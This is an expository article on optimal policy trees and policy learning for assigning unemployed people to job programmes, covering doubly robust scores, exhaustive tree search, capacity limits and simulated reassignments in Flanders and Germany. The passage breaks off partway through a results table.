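# Optimal policy trees for assigning people to programmes, and the conditions for using learned allocation rules safely

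## From the effects of programmes to a rule for assigning people

An optimal policy tree is a short sequence of yes-or-no questions that assigns each person to one of several programmes. A computer uses data on past participants to pick the questions that make the estimated average outcome across everyone as high as possible. Economists and statisticians developed the method over roughly two decades and have studied it mostly on job training and other help for the unemployed. The field is called policy learning, where "policy" means a rule for deciding who gets what.

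A 45-year-old man who lost a warehouse job two months ago meets a caseworker, the employment office official who assigns people to programmes. The caseworker can offer him job-search help, a training course, or a wage subsidy that pays part of his salary to an employer who hires him. The caseworker can also leave him to look for work alone, which counts as a programme too because it is one of the options.

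### Potential outcomes and effects

Suppose the office cares about how many months each person works over the next two years. The man from the warehouse has four possible totals, one for each programme, which statisticians call his potential outcomes. Y(a) denotes his outcome under programme a. He will go through only one programme, so the office will see only one of these outcomes, however good its records are.

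The effect of the course on him is the difference between two potential outcomes, Y(course) − Y(nothing). Nobody can compute that for a single person, but averages are within reach. The average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over the whole population. The conditional average treatment effect is the mean among people who share the same recorded characteristics X, such as age, schooling and past earnings:

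τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here 1 stands for the course, 0 for no course, and E for an average. A hypothetical office with three equal-sized groups of clients shows why the distinction matters.

| Group | Months in work with nothing | Months in work with the course | Effect of the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent job, vocational qualification | 18 | 17 | −1 |
| Recent job, no qualification | 10 | 14 | +4 |
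| No recent job, no qualification | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The course adds one month of work on average, so evaluators would conclude that it helps. Sending everyone on it would still be a mistake. The first group loses a month of work, perhaps because the classes leave less time for the job search, and the third group gains nothing.

### Rules, their value and regret

An allocation rule, or policy, is a function π that takes a person's recorded characteristics and returns a programme. Its policy value is the average outcome that would result if the office assigned everyone by that rule:

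V(π) = E[Y(π(X))]

In the invented office, the value is 10.7 months if no one gets a programme, 11.7 months if everyone gets the course, and 12 months if only the middle group gets it.

Few offices can choose any assignment rule they like. The law may forbid them to use sex or ethnic origin, the budget may limit the number of places, and staff may need a rule they can apply at the desk. The rules that satisfy these constraints form the permitted class. Regret is the policy value lost by using a given rule instead of the best rule in that class.

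Regret depends on which rules are permitted. If the office may ask only whether someone has worked recently, no rule can separate the first group from the second, and the best attainable value drops from 12 to 11.7. A rule that reaches 11.7 then has zero regret, although a finer rule would do better. To judge whether this is the right benchmark, Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of the field, suggests asking whether the researcher would still choose from the same class of rules if resources were infinite. The answer is yes if the law imposes the limit, but if the limit was only a convenience, the regret figure leaves out a real loss of 0.3 months.

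### Why a forecast of unemployment is not an estimate of benefit

Many employment services already sort people with statistics, and most of their models learn from old records to predict who will stay out of work for a long time. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) names Australia, the Netherlands and Flanders among the places that use statistical profiling of the unemployed. In Germany, long-term unemployment means more than a year out of work, which was about 15% of cases in the data behind *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025). In the set-up that *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) describes, the people with the highest predicted risk get priority for support. Some services may aim instead at those who would benefit most, according to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021), but that requires estimating how much support would help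 each person.

In the table, a risk forecast estimates the first column of numbers, while the last column shows the benefit of the course. If the office has places for one in three clients and gives them to those with the worst prospects, the third group takes the course and the policy value is 10.7 months, the same as if no one had taken it.

The algebra makes the same point without invented numbers. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be Treated?*, a working paper that the journal *Econometrica* published in 2018, split the value of a rule into two parts. With π(x) = 1 for people whom the rule sends on the course and 0 for everyone else, and with μ₀(x) for the average outcome of people of type x who get nothing,

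V(π) = E[μ₀(X)] + E[τ(X) · π(X)]

The forecast μ₀ appears only in the first term, which is the same for every rule, so one rule can be better than another only because of τ, the conditional effect.

Sorting by risk could still work if the people at highest risk happened to gain the most, but that has to be checked. According to *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (2024), nobody has argued in any substance that forecasts of long-term unemployment can double as estimates of what interventions achieve. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) reports a field experiment that nudged college students to renew their financial aid applications before a deadline. With a sample of over 53,000 students, the researchers compared targeting by estimated effect with targeting by the predicted chance that a student would renew anyway. Targeting the students with the lowest predicted chance was detrimental,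 and those in the middle of the range were the most effective target. The same pattern may not hold for job seekers, but the result shows that targeting by risk can fail. An office may also have good reasons to serve the worst-off first even where they gain less, but that choice requires a judgement about whose outcomes count, which a forecast cannot provide.

### What past records must satisfy

The surest way to estimate effects is an experiment that assigns people at random. Employment offices mostly have something else, namely records of what caseworkers chose. A central quantity in such records is the propensity score, the probability that a person with given recorded characteristics received a given programme in the past. Three assumptions let the records stand in for an experiment:

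- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same recorded characteristics, past assignment was unrelated to how they would have fared under each programme, which is false if, say, caseworkers sent the most motivated clients on the course and never wrote motivation down.
- Overlap: people of every recorded type had some chance of each programme.
- No interference: one person's assignment does not change another person's outcome, as it would if a newly trained client took the vacancy that someone else was about to fill.

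If all three hold, an analyst can estimate the value of a rule that no office has used. The simplest method keeps only the people who received the programme the rule would have given them, and weights each one by the inverse of the propensity score. If people of a certain type had a one-in-five chance of taking the course, each one who took it gets a weight of five. The weighted average of their outcomes estimates V(π).

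The arithmetic also shows why overlap matters. Someone who had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being assigned to the programme they received counts as a thousand people, and if the chance was zero, there is nobody to weight. An analyst can check the records for this problem. Unconfoundedness is harder to check because it concerns outcomes that never happened, and Kitagawa and Tetenov call it "non-testable and often controversial" outside experiments.

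### From treatment rules to policy trees

The econometric work on such rules starts with Manski's (2004) *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, which considers a planner who must choose treatments for a varied population using only the results of a randomised experiment of limited size. One natural rule divides people into groups and gives each group whatever worked better for it in the experiment. Manski judged such rules by their worst-case regret across all possible states of the world. As Opocher explains, using finer groups captures individual differences more closely but leaves fewer people in each group to learn from, a trade-off that recurs throughout the later work.

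The economist Jörg Stoye studied the extreme case of this tension in 2009. Suppose the planner records something continuous, such as exact earnings, and assumes nothing about whether similar people respond in similar ways. No two people in the data are then quite alike, and the rule with the smallest worst-case regret is to ignore the experiment and flip a coin for each person. To make use of the data, the planner has to either assume something about how responses vary with people's characteristics or limit which rules to consider.

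Kitagawa and Tetenov restricted the rule. Their method, empirical welfare maximisation, fixes the permitted class in advance, estimates the value of each rule in it by the weighting just described, and picks the highest. They proved that its average regret is at most

C · (M/κ) · √(v/n)

where n is the number of people in the data, M the range of the outcome, κ a lower limit on the chance of either programme, and C a constant. The complexity of the permitted class enters through v, its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension: the largest number of distinct types of people that rules in the class can divide in every possible way. Halving the bound takes four times as many people, and a class four times as complex doubles it. They also proved that no other method can improve on the √(v/n) rate in the worst case. The result is a statistical argument for simple rules, quite apart from whether anyone can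 read them, although it covers regret within the class and not the value that a narrow class gives up.

Kitagawa and Tetenov applied their method to a randomised study of 11,204 adults under the US Job Training Partnership Act. The rules could use only years of education and earnings in the previous year. After subtracting a cost of $774 for each person assigned, offering the services to everyone gained $385 per head over 30 months. The best rule with one cut-off for education and one for earnings assigned 83% of people and gained $687, though the 95% interval ran from a loss of $71 to a gain of $1,445. A rule with no fixed shape gained $1,257, but it divided people into a patchwork of regions on a chart, and Kitagawa and Tetenov thought it might be hard to implement in public policy. Its advantage may also be overstated. Testing a rule on the data that produced it exaggerates its value,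 as the online textbook chapter *Policy Learning I* warns, and a very flexible rule is the most likely to fit chance patterns in those data.

In an experiment the propensity scores are known, but in an employment office somebody has to estimate them, and errors in those estimates make the method's regret shrink more slowly. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2018), a draft of an article that appeared in 2021, combines the weights with predictions of each person's outcome. Regret then shrinks at the same √(v/n) rate, at least in large samples, even when flexible machine-learning models estimate both the propensity scores and the outcomes.

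A test of the approach used data on 19,170 people from an experiment with GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme. Four counties had each assigned people at random, but with different probabilities, so pooling the counties and hiding which one each person came from confounded the data. A plain comparison of averages then put the effect at $208 of income per quarter. Adjusting for the 28 recorded characteristics lowered the estimate to $141, close to the $146 obtained with the true probabilities. The characteristics apparently captured most of what differed between the counties. An office that makes the same adjustment to ordinary administrative records cannot check it this way, because those records don't include the true assignment probabilities.

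All of this concerned a choice between one programme and nothing. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (Zhou, Athey and Wager, 2018; final version 2023) extended the theory to several programmes, which is the choice the caseworker faces. It also gave two algorithms that find the best decision tree of a fixed depth, where depth is the number of questions asked in sequence. A policy tree of depth two uses two questions per person to sort everyone into at most four groups.

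Trees became popular largely because people can read them. Zhou and colleagues observe that many institutions need rules to have a simple form "so that they can be deployed and audited". *Policy Learning I* describes a shallow tree as a couple of if-statements, plain enough for people to discuss whether the right groups get the programme and whether clients might misreport their circumstances to get a better offer. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025), which uses Swiss unemployment records, describes the lack of interpretability as a major barrier to using algorithms for such decisions. It adds that an interpretable rule is not automatically fair.

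A printed tree shows the questions and the programme at the end of each branch. It does not show the propensity scores, the estimated effects or the assumption about what caseworkers left out of the file, and the tree is only as good as they are. Does the fact that anyone can read a short tree make it a good model for the rules that assign people to services, whether a caseworker or an AI system applies them?

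## How an optimal policy tree is fitted

To fit a policy tree, the analyst first estimates the outcome each person in the records would have under each programme, and uses that estimate as the person's score for the programme. A computer then searches all trees of the chosen depth and keeps the one whose assignments have the highest total score. The search uses no other information about what works, so it cannot correct errors in the scores, and these can lead it to choose the wrong tree.

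### From a record to a score

The score combines two models. An outcome model, μ_a(X), predicts the average outcome under programme a for people with characteristics X, and it learns from those who went through that programme. The propensity score, e_a(X), is the chance such people had of getting it. Either model would be enough if it were exactly right: the analyst could fill in every missing outcome with a prediction, or could weight the outcomes that did occur. The doubly robust score does both at once:

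Γ_a = μ_a(X) + 1{D = a} · (Y − μ_a(X)) / e_a(X)

Here D is the programme the person received and Y is the outcome that followed. The term 1{D = a} equals 1 if the person received programme a and 0 otherwise. The statisticians Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao developed scores of this type in the mid-1990s. *Double Machine Learning based Program Evaluation under Unconfoundedness* (Knaus, 2020) uses the same scores for average effects, subgroup effects and assignment rules, so an analyst computes them only once.

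For men like the one from the warehouse, say the models predict 14 months of work with the course and 10 with no programme, and one in five such men took the course. If he took it and worked 16 months, his score for the course is 14 + 2/0.2 = 24 months. His score for no programme is the predicted 10, because he has no outcome under that option to correct the prediction. If he had worked 20 months, his score for the course would be 44, although the period lasts only 24. A single person's score therefore can't be used as a forecast. Dividing by 0.2 counts his surplus over the prediction five times, once for him and once for each of four similar men who did not take the course, so the scores are meaningful only when averaged over many people.

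Those averages are correct even if one of the two models is wrong. For example, 100 people of one type would average 14 months with the course. Twenty of them took it, so the true propensity score is 0.2.

| Outcome model predicts | Assumed propensity score | Average correction | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 0.2 (right) | +2 | 14 |
| 14 (right) | 0.4 (wrong) | 0 | 14 |
| 12 (wrong) | 0.4 (wrong) | +1 | 13 |

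When only the outcome model is wrong, the 20 participants beat their predictions by two months on average. Each surplus is weighted by five, which raises the average over all 100 people by the missing two months. When only the propensity score is wrong, the participants do as well as predicted on average, so the correction averages zero even with the wrong weights. When both models are wrong, the prediction is two months too low and the weights are half as large as they should be. The correction then adds only one month, leaving an error of one month, which is the product of the two mistakes (two months times one half).

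In practice both models are always somewhat wrong, so it helps a great deal that their errors are multiplied together. The typical error of a flexible machine-learning model shrinks slowly. If it shrinks with the fourth root of the number of people, halving it takes 16 times as many people. The product of two such errors shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes four times as many. Zhou and colleagues point out that the regret bound for rules learned by weighting alone shrinks only with the fourth root. According to Knaus, several methods, including random forests and neural networks, can reach the fourth-root rate under suitable conditions.

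Zhou and colleagues compared trees fitted to doubly robust scores with trees fitted by weighting alone, in a simulation with three programmes and ten characteristics, only two of which mattered. They estimated the propensity scores by logistic regression, which is too rigid to reproduce the curved boundaries that governed past assignment. When the sample grew from 1,000 to 2,500 people, the average regret of the doubly robust trees fell from 0.13 to 0.04. The average regret of the weighted trees stayed at about 0.21, and assigning people at random gave 0.87.

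This protection does not cover traits missing from the records, such as motivation. If the participants were unusually motivated, the outcome model overestimates how well everyone else would do in the programme. The correction is calculated from the same participants, who do about as well as predicted, so it averages about zero and the error remains.

Small propensity scores are a problem even when both models are correct, because a single record with a very large weight can determine where a tree splits. Knaus found a few extreme estimates of individual effects in Swiss data on programmes for the unemployed, and made them more stable by rescaling the weights.

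### Cross-fitting and the choice of questions

A flexible model can also fit the records too closely. If the man's own 16 months helped to train the outcome model, the prediction for him would move towards 16 and hide part of the error that the correction is supposed to pick up. Cross-fitting prevents this:

1. Split the records at random into parts of similar size, say five.
2. Set one part aside and fit the outcome models and propensity scores on the other four.
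3. Use those models to make predictions for the people in the part set aside.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, then compute all the scores.

The tree may split on a smaller set of characteristics than the scores adjust for, as *Doubly Robust Fusion of Many Treatments for Policy Learning* (2025) notes. For example, if caseworkers at an employment office treated men and women differently in the past, the scores have to account for sex, even where the law forbids a rule that uses it.

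Choosing the permitted questions takes judgement, because the search does not check whether a question is acceptable. In *Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes*, Hatamyar and Kreif (2023) fitted a depth-two tree to Indonesian data on subsidised health insurance and infant deaths. The tree assigned no insurance to mothers who had secondary education and held a "poor card", a document that certifies poverty. They remark that a policymaker would probably not want such a rule, and that dropping the card from the permitted questions would be easy.

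### Four groups and one question

To illustrate the goal of the search, suppose an office has four equally large groups of clients and one training course, and the scores are exactly right.

| Group | Effect on months in work | Train everyone | One-question tree | Depth-two tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, little past work | +4 | trained | trained | trained |
| Young, much past work | −2 | trained | not trained | not trained |
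| Old, little past work | +1 | trained | trained | trained |
| Old, much past work | +1 | trained | not trained | trained |
| **Average gain over no training** | | **1.0** | **1.25** | **1.5** |

A tree with a single question can split clients by age or by past work. Training adds one month on average for both young and old clients, so a tree that splits by age trains everyone and the value stays at 1.0. If the tree splits by past work instead, training adds an average of 2.5 months for clients with little past work and subtracts 0.5 for the rest. Training only those with little past work adds 2.5 months for half the population, or 1.25 months per client on average.

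Because that tree is simple, it puts older and younger clients with much past work in the same end group. The older clients would each gain a month from training but go without it, because the younger ones would lose two months. A second question, put only to people with much past work, separates them by age and raises the gain to 1.5. The best-score rule, which gives each person the programme with the highest score and has no limit on complexity, achieves the same gain. In real data, that rule usually divides people far more finely than a short tree can.

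### Prediction trees and causal trees

Decision trees have other uses, such as prediction, and the diagrams look much the same. A prediction tree groups people with similar outcomes and gives each group a forecast. In the example, it might well split on past work because past work predicts future work, whether or not training helps anyone.

A causal tree groups people by how much a programme changes their outcomes and estimates an effect for each end group. That is closer to what the office needs, but Athey and Wager observe that methods for estimating conditional effects are designed to keep the squared error of the estimates small, while policy learning is designed to keep regret small. If every effect in the table were three months larger, the four groups would gain 7, 1, 4 and 4 months. A causal tree would still split on past work, since the average effect would be 5.5 months on one side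 and 2.5 on the other. The best policy tree would train everyone without splitting, because every group gains from training and splitting helps a policy only when the best programme differs between groups.

A causal forest, which averages many causal trees, is a common way to estimate the effects that go into the scores used to fit a policy tree.

### Searching every tree

Software usually grows prediction trees from the top down. It chooses the split that looks best at that point, does the same within each resulting group, and never revisits earlier choices. Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees* that this greedy method can miss the best tree because it chooses each split without considering later ones.

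In the example above, the greedy method would have worked because past work was the better first question anyway. The effects could instead be +1 for the young with little past work, −1 for the young with much, −1 for the old with little and +1 for the old with much. The average effect of training would then be zero among the young, among the old, among people with little past work and among people with much, so neither question would gain anything by itself. A greedy method that requires each split to bring an improvement would stop there, with a gain of zero. One without that requirement would have no basis for choosing age or past work first, and in a file with 30 characteristics, chance patterns would probably make an irrelevant one look better. A full search tries both questions together and finds the tree that trains the young with little past work and the old with much, which gains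 0.5 months on average.

The effects in real data will rarely cancel so neatly, but greedy search can still do much worse than full search when they don't. In the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, greedy trees fitted to doubly robust scores from 2,500 people had an average regret of 0.19, nearly five times that of the trees from full search.

Full search would be hopeless if the computer had to write out every tree. It doesn't have to, because once the first question is fixed, the best tree for the people on one side does not depend on the people on the other. The procedure can therefore call itself on ever smaller groups:

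```
best_tree(people, depth):
    if depth is 0, or no question separates these people:
        for each programme, add up these people's scores
        return the programme with the highest total, and that total

    for each permitted characteristic:
        for each cut-off between values found among these people:
            left  = people at or below the cut-off
            right = people above the cut-off
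            total = total of best_tree(left, depth - 1)
                  + total of best_tree(right, depth - 1)
            if total is the highest so far:
                keep this question, its two subtrees and the total

    return the question, subtrees and total kept
```

The result is exact: no tree of that depth has a higher total score.

Computing time rises steeply with depth. With n people and p characteristics that take many values, there are about n × p possible first questions, and each requires a search for the best next question on both sides. The time grows roughly as (n × p) to the power of the depth. Cussens and colleagues timed policytree, a widely used package for the statistical language R, on 2,000 simulated people with ten continuous characteristics and three programmes. A depth-two tree took 3.6 seconds and a depth-three tree took 12 hours. With half as many people,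 the depth-three search took an hour and a half, an eighth of the time.

Characteristics with few values take much less time to search, since a yes-or-no item allows only one cut-off. The same package took 41 minutes to fit a depth-three tree with two programmes to data on 10,000 people with 60 such items.

### Making the search faster

Some shortcuts still guarantee an optimal tree. The program by Cussens and colleagues, fastpolicytree, skips splits that cannot beat the best one found so far. Suppose the best split so far has a total score of 520 months, and the program has just calculated a total of 500 for another cut-off. The next cut-off moves three people from the right side to the left. If each person's highest and lowest scores differ by four months, the move can add at most 12. The new total cannot exceed 512, so the program does not need to compute it.

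The program also stores the best tree it finds for each group of people, so it doesn't have to search for it again. For example, people who are under 30 and have little past work form the same group whichever question comes first. These and some smaller changes cut the 12-hour search to 14 minutes and the 41-minute search to five and a half seconds, and the trees had exactly the same total scores as before.

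An older way to save time is to try fewer split points, such as every tenth observed value of past earnings instead of every one. The resulting tree may fall short of the best one, though usually not by much. Cussens and colleagues compared the estimated values of trees from the coarse and the exact search. In samples of 1,000 people, the typical difference was 0.003 to 0.005, in data where outcomes commonly varied by more than one unit. With 10,000 people or more, the difference was zero to three decimal places. At those sizes their exact search was also faster. For 100,000 people and 20 programmes, it took 12 hours, while the coarse search in the older package took 44.

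Another approximation fits an optimal tree of moderate depth and then grows a further small tree inside each end group. By default, the open-source Python package mcf fits an optimal tree of depth three and then adds one more question in each of the eight end groups, according to its guide, *Optimal Policy Allocation*. The guide states that the combined tree is not optimal. The first tree is chosen without regard to the questions that will follow it, so this method, like greedy splitting, will miss two questions that work only as a pair if one belongs to the upper tree and the other to the lower.

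The loss may still be small. Bodory, Mascolo and Lechner (2024), in *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest*, tried the combined method on data from Oregon's 2008 lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The outcome was whether a person saw a primary care doctor within a year. An optimal tree of depth three raised the estimated share who did to 53.5%, and an optimal tree of depth two with one further question raised it to 52.7%. At a total depth of four, the full search and the combined method both reached 53.5%.

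Faster software makes deeper trees possible, and Cussens and colleagues expect this to help practitioners find better rules. Even with faster software, though, a tree of depth four can have 16 end groups, which leaves fewer people to learn from in each group and makes the tree harder to read. The mcf package sets a minimum size to prevent very small end groups. By default, the minimum is a tenth of the size the groups would have if they were all equal, or 125 people for a tree with eight end groups and 10,000 records.

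### Limited places as costs

The search as described gives every end group its best programme, even if that means sending three-quarters of all clients on a course with places for a quarter. Analysts usually correct this by subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's score for the course and raising that amount until the number of people assigned fits the number of places. Actual costs are subtracted in the same way. Kitagawa and Tetenov, for example, subtracted $774 per person in their study of job training. In the mcf package, the user can set the largest permitted share for each programme, and the software calculates the amounts to subtract.

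In the first four-group example, subtracting any amount between one and four months from each person's gain from the course keeps the best-score rule within the limited supply of places. Only the young with little past work would still gain from the course after the subtraction, so the places go to the people who gain most from them. An office that wants the highest average outcome should allocate limited places this way.

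A short tree responds less smoothly as the deduction from each trained person's gain rises. With a deduction of two months, the one-question tree still assigns training to everyone with little past work, because they gain 2.5 months on average. They make up half of all clients, but there are places for only a quarter. Once the deduction exceeds 2.5 months, the tree assigns training to nobody. No deduction fills the places exactly, because each end group of a one-question tree in this example contains half the clients.

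The same lumpiness affects practical software. The guide to mcf describes a multiplier for cases where the automatic prices fail to keep a programme within its limit. In the Oregon exercise, Bodory and colleagues assumed that Medicaid could cover only about half of the people. Their depth-two tree gave it to 46%, which left some places empty. The tree does not determine what happens to leftover places or who waits when an end group is too large, so an office would have to decide. The prices also depend on the mix of clients in the old records. If a factory closes and the office suddenly sees many more people of the type the tree sends on the course, the tree will exceed the course's limit.

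### What the regret guarantee covers

For trees found by full search on doubly robust scores, Zhou and colleagues proved that regret is at most of the order

κ · √(V/n)

where n is the number of people in the data and κ measures the complexity of the permitted trees. V is the largest average squared difference between the scores that two permitted trees would collect for the same person. With only two programmes, κ is at most proportional to the square root of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension v, which brings back the rate √(v/n) from the simpler case. *Doubly Robust Fusion of Many Treatments for Policy Learning*, which merges programmes into groups before it fits a tree, arrives at a bound of the same form.

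The square of κ grows roughly in proportion to the number of end groups, but only with the logarithm of the number of characteristics. Adding a level of questions doubles the number of end groups, so keeping the bound the same takes about twice as many people. Lengthening the list of permitted questions requires far fewer extra people.

The guarantee compares the fitted tree only with the best tree of the same depth. In the four-group example, the one-question tree has zero regret by this measure, but more data would never close its gap to the best-score rule, because older clients with much past work would go without training even in a sample of a million.

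The result also requires unconfoundedness, overlap and bounded outcomes, and the product of the two models' errors must shrink fast enough. Unconfoundedness fails if caseworkers relied on something they never recorded, and the fitted tree can then converge to the wrong assignments as the data grow. Some methods allow for a limited amount of this hidden confounding, but they produce more cautious rules. The theorem also assumes that the search found the tree with the highest total, so it does not cover trees from the approximate searches.

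Finally, the guarantee describes how fast regret shrinks in large samples but is little guide to its size in a given sample. The published bound multiplies √(V/n) by a constant of more than 435. Suppose an office has 10,000 records and two programmes, and the months in work of similar people typically vary by six around their average. V is then at least 144, and the bound is more than 50 months, even though the outcome is measured over only 24. Zhou and colleagues say that the constants could be tightened, and regret in their simulations was far smaller than this calculation suggests.

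### Scores or predicted effects?

Doubly robust scores are the theoretically recommended input, but individual scores are very noisy, as with the man whose score was 44 months of work out of a possible 24. A search over thousands of possible splits can choose ones that fit this noise rather than a real pattern. The alternative is to use the estimated effect for people with the same characteristics, or the predicted outcome under each programme. These inputs are smoother because they depend only on a person's characteristics, not on how that person fared.

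Hatamyar and Kreif compared depth-two trees fitted to doubly robust scores with depth-two trees fitted to estimated effects. They used simulated data with ten characteristics and one programme that people either received or did not. Their benchmark was the gain from assigning people according to their true effects rather than doing the exact opposite for everyone, and they measured how much of that gain each tree achieved. They estimated effects in several ways, including causal forests, Knaus's method with rescaled weights, and BART, a Bayesian method that adds up many small trees.

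| Simulated situation | People | Method | Tree fitted to scores | Tree fitted to effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common outcome, effects unrelated to characteristics | 500 | Causal forest | 40% | 89% |
| Rare outcome, complex effects | 1,000 | Knaus's method | 62% | 69% |
| Rare outcome, complex effects | 5,000 | Causal forest | 73% | 72% |
| Common outcome, complex effects | 500 | Knaus's method | 36% | 31% |
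| Rare outcome, complex effects | 500 | BART | 55% | 8% |

Hatamyar and Kreif conclude that trees fitted to estimated effects do better than trees fitted to doubly robust scores. Their results support this in many, but not all, of the situations they tried. The gain was largest where the effect did not vary with the recorded characteristics. The correct tree then treats almost everyone alike, and noise in the scores probably led the search to split people into meaningless groups. Trees fitted to estimated effects did worst with BART in a small sample, where the estimates were poor and the tree had no other information to use. Doubly robust scores did much better there.

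With a rare outcome and 5,000 people, the two approaches performed almost equally well. Even a depth-two tree fitted to the true effects reached only 79% of the yardstick in that situation, so most of the remaining shortfall came from the limit on depth. Hatamyar and Kreif acknowledge that real files often hold many more characteristics than the simulations did, and that the formulas used to generate the data may have been too easy for the estimators. They also accept that a tree fitted to estimated effects has no regret guarantee.

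Athey and Wager stress that an analyst can find a nearly optimal rule within a simple class without accurately modelling how effects vary across all types of people. Fitting the tree to estimated effects loses this advantage, because the quality of the tree then depends on the accuracy of the model that produced the estimates.

Practice still varies. The policytree package was written for doubly robust scores, while Bodory and colleagues fit their trees to outcomes predicted by a modified causal forest, which is designed to reduce selection bias as it forms groups. For an office with tens of thousands of records and reasonable overlap, doubly robust scores seem the safer default. With a small sample or a rare outcome, it makes sense to fit both trees and check whether they assign people to the same programmes.

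The choice between scores and estimated effects also affects how good a finished tree appears. In the Indonesian insurance data, Hatamyar and Kreif estimated the same tree's advantage as 1.3 percentage points of infant mortality using scores and 0.6 using estimated effects. Their simulations suggested that the lower figure was closer to the truth. Bodory and colleagues split their records into three parts to avoid evaluating a tree on the data used to build it. They use 40% to train the forest, 40% to predict outcomes and fit the tree, and 20% to measure how well the finished tree performs.

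## What short trees gain and lose in simulated reassignments

The price of readability is the policy value that a short tree gives up against the best-score rule:

price of readability = V(best-score rule) − V(tree)

In the earlier example with four groups of clients, the one-question tree lost 0.25 months per client. For a fair comparison, both rules must be subject to the same limits on places.

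Researchers have estimated this loss for several employment services in simulations. They estimate how long each past client would have worked under each programme, reassign the clients, and average the estimated outcomes. They usually compare the result with the caseworkers' own assignments and with a lottery for the same number of places.

### Training places in Flanders

In *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2020) used records of more than 60,000 people in Flanders who lost a job and began claiming benefits between December 2014 and June 2016. They estimated effects with a modified causal forest and followed people for 30 months after a programme began.

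Short vocational training took just under four months and added 3.4 months of employment on average, compared with no programme. Long vocational training took about seven months and added 1.0 month. Orientation training, which helps people settle on an occupation, took only about a month but reduced employment by 1.4 months. This is probably partly because 45% of its participants entered another programme within three months of finishing, and people search less for a job while they attend a programme, which economists call the lock-in effect.

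The simulated rules aimed to increase months in employment and reduce months in unemployment, with equal weight on each.

| Assignment | Share in short / long / orientation training | Average months employed | Months employed, people moved | Months unemployed, people moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 2.1% / 2.0% / 1.8% | 16.1 | – | – |
| Lottery | 2.0% / 1.9% / 1.9% | 16.1 | +0.9% | −0.1% |
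| Best-score rule, no limits | 97.3% / 0.2% / 0.2% | 19.4 | +21.9% | −18.5% |
| Best-score rule, existing places | 2.1% / 2.0% / 1.8% | 16.4 | +19.3% | −8.0% |
| Depth-3 tree, existing places | 2.0% / 2.0% / 1.8% | 16.3 | +15.0% | −4.2% |
| Depth-4 tree, existing places | 2.1% / 2.0% / 1.8% | 16.4 | +14.6% | −6.7% |

The caseworkers did about as well as the lottery. One possible reason is that the employment service judged them by job placement, with targets such as 70% of participants in work within six months of training. Such a target rewards caseworkers for choosing people who would have found work anyway. The comparison may also be unfair to them, because it assumes unconfoundedness and so misses good judgement based on information they didn't record.

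Without limits on places, the best-score rule sends nearly everyone on the short course. The estimate of 19.4 months is far from anything in the data, where only about 2% of people took that course. Cockx and colleagues defend the assumption of no interference because the programmes are small compared with the labour force, but that argument fails if 97% of the unemployed enrol.

With the existing programme places, the depth-3 tree achieves 78% of the best-score rule's gain in employment for the people moved, but only 52% of its reduction in unemployment. Cockx and colleagues put the combined figure at about 70% for this tree and 78% for the depth-4 tree.

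Averaged over everyone, the gain is only 0.2 to 0.3 months, or six to nine days. About 6% of people were in training, so even if every place went to somebody new, about 88% of clients would have no programme either before or after the change. The headline gain of 15% or 19% applies only to people whose assignment changes.

Those percentages are also a poor way to rank rules, because each rule moves different people, so the policy value is the safer measure. Cockx and colleagues tried two versions of the best-score rule within existing places, and both averaged 16.4 months, but the gain for people moved was 13.6% in one and 19.3% in the other. Similarly, the depth-3 tree has a higher percentage gain in employment than the depth-4 tree but a slightly lower average for the whole population.

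The tree did much better than some simple priority rules an office might choose by hand. People who were moved gained 9.9% when scarce places went first to those with the worst prospects without a programme, 6.6% when priority went to those with the longest past unemployment, and 4.4% when it went to those with little or no Dutch.

### The Flemish tree in words

The depth-3 tree asks each person at most three questions:

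- **Aged 28.2 or younger:** no programme.
- **Older, born in an Eastern EU country:** short vocational training for those with at most nine months of work in Belgium in the last two years, and long vocational training for the rest.
- **Older, born anywhere else, including Belgium:** orientation training for those who know no Dutch, and no programme for the rest.

Anyone can see from this that most places would go to recent immigrants. Cockx and colleagues point out that using birthplace and language might be legally or politically unacceptable. If so, an office could remove those questions and refit the tree.

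The tree assigns some people to orientation training even though it reduces employment on average. For people with little or no Dutch, the estimated effect was slightly positive, though statistically indistinguishable from zero. The better courses also had few places. When Cockx and colleagues fixed only the total number of places, a depth-3 tree put every trainee on the short course. Average employment rose to 16.5 months, more than the best-score rule achieved with the existing mix of courses. In this simulation, keeping the mix fixed reduced employment more than limiting the rule to three questions did. However, the data did not include course costs, so changing the mix might increase spending.

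The depth-4 tree is harder to defend. One of its splits is based on whether a person became unemployed in December 2014, the first month in the data. Among certain older immigrants, the tree assigns long vocational training to people who became unemployed that month and no programme to people who became unemployed later. All future clients will be in the later group, so the split can't help an office assign them. Some of the improvement from 70% to 78% may depend on this split.

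### Long-term unemployed people in Germany

The loss from keeping trees readable was larger in Germany. *Active Labour Market Policies for the Long-Term Unemployed* (Goller, Harrer and colleagues, 2021) covers about 300,000 people who were unemployed and receiving means-tested benefits at the end of 2009. The programmes were training in how to apply for jobs, help with overcoming obstacles to employment, and private placement services. All three raised average employment by 26 to 54 days over three years, and placement services had the largest effect for both men and women.

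The simulation reassigned a random 10,000 of these people. Assignment by caseworkers and by lottery again led to the same result, 171.3 days of regular employment over the three years.

| Rule, within existing places | Average days employed | Gain over caseworkers | Share of best-score gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-score rule | 178.2 | 6.9 | 100% |
| Depth-2 tree | 172.5 | 1.2 | 18% |
| Depth-3 tree | 174.0 | 2.8 | 40% |
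| Depth-4 tree | 174.4 | 3.2 | 46% |

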